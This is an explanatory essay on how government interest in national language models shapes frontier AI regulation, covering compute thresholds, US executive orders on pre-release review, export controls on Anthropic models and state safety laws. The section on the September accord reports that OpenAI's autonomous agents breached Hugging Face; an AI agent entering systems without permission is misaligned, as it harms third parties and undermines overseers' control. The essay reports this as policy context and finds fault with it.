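# How governments' interest in national language models shapes the regulation of frontier AI

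## Why governments want language models of their own

A national language model is one that a country builds with its government's money, computing power or backing so that it has one of its own. Switzerland, Singapore, India, Bulgaria and the United Arab Emirates all have at least one. Most of these projects took shape after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the same years, governments began to write safety rules for the most capable AI systems, such as testing and reporting requirements or limits on release, to prevent serious harm. Sometimes the same ministry supports the national model and writes the safety rules. Its officials then have a reason to be lenient if they want the model to succeed or fear falling behind another country.

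### Language models and the frontier

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions more accurate. After trillions of tokens, the model can translate, answer questions and write software. A second, much shorter round of training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Chatbots run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as comparing and booking flights.

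A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. A model can lose that status without changing, because others overtake it. This definition is awkward for legislators, who need a test that a company can apply to its own model in advance.

ChatGPT mattered to governments mainly because it was the first language model to reach the general public. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025), a survey written with Ukraine's choices in mind, describes what followed. OpenAI kept its model private, so companies and research teams elsewhere tried to reproduce it. Few of them had the computing power, and states started paying for supercomputers and data centres. Governments also revised AI strategies that were only a few years old because they worried that a handful of firms would monopolise the technology. Brazil, for example, committed $4.2 billion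 to AI, including $200 million for a national language model.

### The case for a national model

Language and culture are usually the first reasons. Developers train on the text they can find, and most of it is in English. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a decision framework for governments, give Khmer, Burmese and Lao as examples of languages that many global models cover badly. Some of them worked on SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asia, whose team found no good tests for Lao or Khmer and had to write its own. Local training can improve a model's performance in a language. In a December 2024 study that Bondarenko and colleagues cite, the Bulgarian model BgGPT was among the best performers on Bulgarian school exams and in some cases beat ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. But its lead was clearest over models of its own size, and it's unclear how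 long such a lead lasts once foreign companies train larger models on more Bulgarian text.

Governments also want to depend less on foreign suppliers. A company abroad can raise its prices, change its model or withdraw the service, and it decides how the model describes a country's history and politics. Lu and colleagues quote a 2025 industry report in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the business market for language models accessed over the internet. Sovereign AI is the usual name for the policy aim of keeping AI models, data and computing power under a state's own control. Few states control all three. Switzerland, for example, owns its national model outright but trained it on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

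Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly ease this worry, since a government that has a copy can keep using it whatever the developer does next. But the licence may restrict how the model can be used. When Singapore's SEA-LION team began work, the licence for Meta's first LLaMA model barred commercial use, and partly for that reason the team trained its own small models from scratch.

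The security case for a national model is that records sent abroad may come under foreign law, and that a state can't guarantee a service during a crisis such as a cyberattack if the provider is outside its territory. Both points are sound, but they support running a model at home more than training one there. A government can meet most of the need by running a downloaded foreign model on its own servers or having a vendor install a commercial model in its systems.

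Economic gain is the hardest of the four to show in advance. Governments hope that building a model will create skilled jobs, give local start-ups something to build on and keep fees in the country. Lu and colleagues accept this for countries that want a technology economy, but add that a country that lives from farming or mining may rationally prefer to buy. *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on national AI policies from the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the technology industry, takes a harsher view. It concludes that those policies have largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves public money. It also concludes that claims about the public good need scrutiny.

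### Hogarth's prediction and the race argument

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. He saw three sources of instability: commercial AI would create vast companies and destroy millions of jobs; military AI might give supremacy to whichever state invested first; and more general AI would speed up science, so the leading state might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor. He thought governments would have to respond, and he expected them to protect national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. He thought the resulting arms race would bring powerful AI sooner.

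He already had some evidence. South Korea had announced $863 million for AI research in 2016, partly because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, and China had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Hogarth also listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them. Funding research came first and nationalising companies last. The second was helping to set standards and regulations so that the technology develops in a way that suits the state's own concerns and companies. He thus treated regulation as a way for states to compete years before anyone had drafted a law on frontier models. He didn't welcome AI nationalism. He wanted AI to become a global public good, but thought a period of nationalism would probably come first.

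Parts of Hogarth's forecast now look wrong. He thought that smaller states such as Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could in theory compete directly with the US and China, because even the leading companies' computing bills were small beside a government's budget. But by the second version of SEA-LION, its developers found that frontier models were growing so fast that training a comparable one from scratch had become impractical for a government team. Hogarth also predicted that the US government would avoid antitrust action against Google or Amazon for fear of helping China, but it sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

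Hogarth took the reasoning behind that second prediction from notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had prepared for a Senate hearing. In the notes, the answer to a proposed break-up was that it "strengthens Chinese companies". The same reasoning, applied to a safety rule, becomes the race argument, which is the claim that the rule should be weakened, delayed or dropped because it would let a rival state get ahead.

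General talk of a race is much more common than the race argument itself, which is that a particular rule will make a country lose its position to a rival. A writer for the AI Now Institute describes arms-race rhetoric as the main form of AI nationalism, and quotes an American national security commission that wrote in 2021 that "we must win the AI competition" with China. People can use such a statement to justify a research budget or an export ban, or make it without proposing any policy. Whether the race argument is right about a rule depends on how close the rival is and how much the rule slows development, which researchers study with formal models of a race.

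### Building, buying and what it costs

A government can get a language model without training one. Lu and colleagues list the options in order of increasing cost and control. The cheapest are to pay a company for each token processed or to license a private copy of its model. The middle options are hybrids. A government can license a commercial model and train it further on its own data, or give a purchased model access to documents kept in the government's own database. It can also partner with companies, as France and Germany did in November 2025 with the French developer Mistral and the German software firm SAP. The most expensive options are for the government to build its own model, either by adapting an open-weight model or by training one from scratch.

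They ask governments to judge these routes on seven criteria: sovereignty, security and privacy, cost, economic development, available talent and infrastructure, fit with national language and law, and the pace of change. They don't recommend a single route, and most countries combine them. Training is getting cheaper, which favours waiting, but countries learn to train models only by doing it, so a country that waits builds up what they call capability debt. Building badly can also waste money. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

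Singapore has changed its approach as conditions changed. It decided to build its own models in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, and trained two small ones from scratch. For the next two versions it adapted open-weight models, reaching 70 billion parameters. It then went down to 27 billion because users in the region couldn't afford to run anything larger.

Switzerland took the most demanding route with Apertus, a model built by two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English, according to *Apertus*, the technical report on the first version (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Unlike most open-weight developers, the team published the training data and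 code as well as the parameters. It also designed the data collection to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, although Switzerland is not in the EU. If a website's owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, the team removed that site's pages even from copies made years earlier.

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, told Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that full openness makes some data unavailable and hurts performance. In the same article, Federico Magnolfi, of a Swiss company that uses Apertus in its products, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025. His estimate deserves some weight because he is a satisfied user. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, many of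 them confidential, but the Zurich agency Liip did not yet consider it ready for client projects. When ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, a project leader, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about three months and some six million GPU hours to train (GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic). The state owns the machine, so the project was not billed for computing time. The Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme that includes Apertus, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU hours and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, and Olmo 3.1, a fully open American model, cost about $2.75 million. Both work out at two dollars per GPU hour, and at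 that rate Apertus would have cost around $12 million. None of these figures covers salaries or failed experiments. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run.

Companies seldom publish such figures for frontier models, so the comparison has to rely on hardware use. Meta ran about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days on the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, which would cost about $40 million at the same two dollars per GPU-hour. The scale has grown since. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) note in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that states and large technology companies have announced data centres with 100,000 GPUs. The main section of Switzerland's machine has 10,752, and Apertus used at most 4,096 of them. Three months on 100,000 GPUs would cost more than $400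 million if the price were still two dollars per GPU-hour.

### Compute thresholds

The gap in computing power directly affects the law, because many legislators use training compute to identify the frontier models they want to regulate. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount above which a law treats a model as needing stricter rules. Common thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, used in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, used in South Korean and American rules. Legislators use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

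A simple approximation gives the number:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working back from the error to decide how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60% of a threshold of 10^25 and 6% of a threshold of 10^26.

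For Apertus, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted in more detail and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. The formula leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, but it is accurate enough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The formula counts only the active parameters, because the rest do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European threshold, while the correct count is 3.3 × 10^24. The table applies the formula to parameter and token counts that Lu and colleagues collected from developers' reports.

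| Model | Developer | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI, US non-profit | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek, China | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Falcon-H1 | state research institute, United Arab Emirates | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Apertus | public institutions, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
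| Llama 3 | Meta, US | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Only Meta's model passes 10^25 FLOP, and none of the five reaches 10^26. The Swiss team would have needed to run the same 4,096 GPUs for more than three and a half years to train Apertus with 10^26 FLOP. Adapting an existing model adds very little compute. Singapore's team used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on another 200 billion tokens of text, roughly 1% of what training such a model from scratch requires.

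Many national models therefore fall outside the rules for frontier models. A government can adopt strict rules for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, knowing that they will apply to a few foreign companies and not to its own project. This can be justified on safety grounds, since a model two years behind the best probably adds little new danger. But compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. DeepSeek V3 came close to the leading models of its day with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3. And a government that wants its national model to catch up with the frontier may one day find that model above the threshold, which would make where to set the threshold a question of industrial policy.

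Rules also soften for domestic reasons, such as lobbying by local companies, so a weak rule in a country with a national model does not by itself prove that foreign competition weakened it. Better evidence is a change to a clause, threshold, deadline or exemption from one version to the next, together with an official's statement that foreign competition was the reason. The same three questions apply to each country: what did the government fund, what rule did it write, and what changed in the rule because of other states?

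## United States: government review of models before release

The United States government has not paid for a national language model, and hasn't needed to, because American companies train most frontier models at their own expense. Federal officials have had to decide how closely to inspect those models and how much to help the companies. In under three years, they required reporting on the largest models, dropped that requirement and left no federal rule in place, and then introduced a voluntary review before release. The maximum length of that review fell from 90 days to 30 shortly after President Donald Trump said the plan could get in the way of the country's lead over China.

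### From compulsory reports to the AI Action Plan

On October 30, 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Joe Biden signed the first federal safety rule for frontier models as an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models that learn mainly from biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Officials could read the results but couldn't delay a release. No model publicly known at the time had reached 10^26 FLOP, so in practice the rule was for the next generation of models.

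Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. NOTUS reported that technology groups had threatened to challenge it. Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation", as Adam Conner quotes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This is a complaint about regulation in general rather than the race argument, since it doesn't mention a rival.

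Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, NIST. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include other frontier companies. In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models.

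A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* quotes the plan's premise that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance". But the plan also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration's strategy for winning the race thus already included government testing, provided that companies took part voluntarily.

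Public money went mainly to science. In November 2025 Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI, and in December the department announced more than $320 million for it. That month representatives of 24 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, met White House officials to coordinate on the programme (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). The Genesis Mission makes the government a partner of companies whose models it may later have to review, although it isn't a national language model. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, attended the December meeting. Six months later, Trump's order on model review gave the science adviser a say in which models it would cover.

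### Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in. The company described the model as too dangerous for public release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). No federal rule required Anthropic to restrict access, but it let only selected partners use the model, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

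The same skill is useful to attackers and defenders, and the model alarmed intelligence officials and security companies, according to NOTUS. Fortune (2026) reported in an Associated Press story that banks were worried too. Their concern may be one reason the Treasury, which is seldom much involved in testing software, later got a leading role in the review.

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of large developers with such agreements to five. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that CAISI would lead the tests before the models' public release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), companies saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials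 were already comparing the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

### From 90 days to 30

The draft order was milder than that comparison suggested. It would have invited developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, according to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The White House planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air, Lawfare reported. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

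He signed a revised version on June 2, without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role. BGR adds that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Both versions made participation voluntary and ruled out a licensing system.

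The second version's change to the 90-day period is close to direct evidence that the argument about racing China weakened a safety rule. In the days between the two versions, President Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for delaying the first. But he never said he objected to the 90 days specifically, and people around him gave other explanations.

Most of those explanations involve lobbying. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the president on the morning of the ceremony and "derailed it", according to an official quoted in Lawfare's account. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had agreed to CAISI testing two weeks earlier, also spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the three had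 persuaded the White House to drop the signing, with support from economic advisers and the vice president's staff. Musk publicly denied pressing for the cancellation, PYMNTS noted. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", while some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said it was that several chief executives couldn't come.

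The evidence about the 30-day period also points to lobbying. According to a source cited in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the 30-day period, kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases. A company would have that objection even if China had no good models. But the industry was not united. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the vetting system in the May draft.

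Lobbying and the race argument are hard to separate here because Sacks makes the race argument himself. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that largely caught up with the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the US slowed itself down (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reposted from CNBC).

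Kimi K3 lends the argument some support. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a 90-day wait could use up most of an American model's time as the best on the market, while a 30-day wait would use up much less. But a review delays the release of a finished model without stopping the company from training the next one, so the company is more likely to lose customers than its technical lead. The scheme was also voluntary and 90 days was the maximum, so a developer worried about a close rival could have offered two weeks or no time at all.

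CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* attributes the shorter period to a probable compromise between officials worried about national security and others closer to industry. This explanation fits the evidence best. Mythos explains why an administration that had revoked Biden's order wrote one of its own, and why Trump signed it twelve days after disparaging it. Industry pressure, partly expressed as fear of China, explains why the government got 30 days. It is unclear how much Trump's own concern about China added to that pressure.

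### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to "covered frontier models", a category that the order leaves officials to define. Under its terms, a review would run as follows:

1. A developer with a model in training or testing asks the government whether the model is covered.
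2. Officials assess the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified set of tests. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, are responsible for developing these tests.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
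4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair weaknesses in their systems.
6. The developer releases the model more widely, at a time of its own choosing.

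The order's 30-day period ends with the model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else, so a cautious developer could spend a month with the government and several more with partners. A developer could also skip the process, because the order contains no penalty and expressly doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

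Biden's order selected models by training compute, an imperfect proxy for danger. Trump's selects them by what they can do, which is in principle better for safety. But because the test is secret, companies can't know the result in advance, and outsiders can't check whether officials set the threshold sensibly or apply it equally to every company. Trump's order is also narrower than Biden's because its tests cover only cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order.

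CAISI, which has agreements to test models, does not appear in the order. Its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role, and an intelligence agency makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and notes that agencies could use the review period to look for offensive as well as defensive uses of a model. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. The government therefore wants early access both to find out what an attacker could do with a model and to use the model itself.

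The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The agencies must pay for the work from their existing budgets.

### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone who was not an American national, including people living in the United States. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all users. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned that people had found ways to get around the models' safeguards. The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

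The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one that covered all foreigners everywhere.

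On June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) described. Four days later the department lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

This episode suggests that competition does not always loosen American rules. The administration wanted the world to use American AI, yet it cut off every foreign customer of a leading American company overnight. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that this damaged the administration's own export policy at a time when other countries already wanted more sovereign AI. Foreign governments that had worried about losing access to an American model now had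 an example of it happening. Rivalry with other states probably still played a part, but here it tightened the rules, since a ban on foreign nationals makes most sense as a way to keep a dangerous capability from foreign adversaries.

Hostility to Anthropic might explain how the government treated that company, but it can't explain why officials soon asked something similar of OpenAI, its main competitor. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling it out. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and was holding back at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

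### An unpublished framework and the charge of licensing

Until that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who got early access to their most powerful models. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now making that choice. One person said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could have new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's letter, which specified who could have Mythos 5.

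The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House decided not to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings on August 4 and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

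By their account, a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the parameters private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This lets officials test something close to what the public will get, but leaves the developer little time to fix any serious problem they find.

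The exemption for open-weight models is the most important of these terms, and it isn't in the June order. It is hard to defend on security grounds, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Competition with China is a plausible reason for the exemption. The AI Action Plan had called for leading American open models, partly for their strategic value, and Chinese developers were catching up with cheap open-weight models. Officials finished drafting the framework about two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. But no official has publicly given this reason, and the exemption also suits American companies that publish open-weight models, such as Nvidia. The evidence that competition with China influenced the exemption is therefore weaker than the evidence for the 90 days, where the president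 mentioned China.

Secrecy also causes practical problems. Companies that officials didn't brief may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework, according to industry sources quoted in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026). On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments, which matters to countries such as the United Kingdom, whose own institute tests American models.

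In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Conner makes the main argument that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, he writes, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president acting alone and in secret, without a law from Congress or a clear way to challenge the action in court. He fears, for example, that officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company while its competitor goes ahead.

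The White House says participation is voluntary, and the text of the June order supports this. A company can still release a model without asking, and there is no public evidence that officials have punished one for staying out of the framework. But if Just Security is right about the law behind the action against Anthropic, that action was literally a licensing requirement, and OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later suggests that a government request now has some of the same force. Conner is mostly right about the government's power. "Licensing" may even be too generous a term, because an ordinary licence comes with published criteria, an application procedure and a way to appeal.

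Who controlled the review became more important than how long it lasted in the less than three months between the fight over a 90-day review and Gold Eagle and the framework. Sacks and his allies had won a short, voluntary review. By July the government had stopped one company's models for 18 days and delayed another's for 12. Both periods were within the 30 days that industry had accepted, but neither company set the terms.

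### The September accord

In late September the administration shifted its focus from individual releases to how companies supervise themselves. A series of security incidents over the summer prompted the change, especially one in which OpenAI's autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) explained.

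The companies made four commitments:

- to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do, and that keep the models from hacking or entering other systems without permission;
- to give an internal team enough power to enforce those controls;
- to have outside auditors assess them;
- to have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress.

The commitment on hacking responds almost directly to the Hugging Face incident, so this safety measure has a domestic cause. The signatories still spoke in terms of competition. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the most prominent advocate of a slower pace, said after the meeting that everyone had to work together to "win safely". None of the four points requires a company to delay a model or show it to the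 government, and there is no enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, though he also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The White House said the companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

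These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which was hard with the original text. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every date with weak standards and an audit that has barely begun. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and with Congress at an impasse, binding rules for American developers have come from the states.

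## United States: state laws and the fight over a single federal rule

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Companies, members of Congress and President Trump have tried several times to stop such laws, often citing competition with China. They want preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has rejected or set aside every attempt so far.

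Supporters of a single federal rule argue that if every state writes its own rules, a developer must comply with as many as fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting requirements. They say this takes time and money and may delay a release, while Chinese developers, who don't face the same burden at home, catch up.

State legislators do introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, but very few concern frontier models. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that compliance costs would lose America its lead, because writing a safety document costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The argument is right, though, that the state laws apply mostly to American developers in practice. They don't exempt Chinese developers, but they use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built strong models with far less.

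### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version California's legislature passed that August covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

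OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that AI needed federal rules because of its importance for "U.S. competitiveness and national security." He also warned that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that Congress had not acted. Anthropic, which would have faced the same rules as OpenAI, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

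Wiener had already narrowed the bill with amendments that dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. He was responding mainly to Anthropic and to developers of open models, who worried more about liability and bureaucracy than about China.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he objected that regulating models based on their size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect". Newsom was plainly protecting a local industry, but his message didn't mention China. The veto is therefore weak evidence that competition with China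 defeats safety rules, though the bill's opponents had made that argument.

### The attempt to freeze state laws

China became more prominent in the debate in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. In March, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House for relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

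Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, turned the freeze into a condition on federal broadband money. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws would give up some of the money. A later compromise cut the freeze to five years. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

In a joint letter opposing the freeze, 260 state legislators from both parties told Congress that states needed to be free to respond to new harms, and 40 attorneys general also objected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the five-year compromise, abandoned it because Congress had not yet passed its own protections for children and privacy.

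The freeze was much broader than the argument about China could support. Many of the laws at risk dealt with matters such as deepfakes or hiring software and had almost no effect on how fast a company could train a frontier model. The vote therefore doesn't show that 99 senators disbelieved the argument.

### The December 2025 order

Supporters of a freeze tried again that autumn, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump made the race argument on November 18, writing on social media that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Congress still left preemption out of the bill it enacted in December, which instead contained what Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* called "very limited guardrails" on military and intelligence uses of AI.

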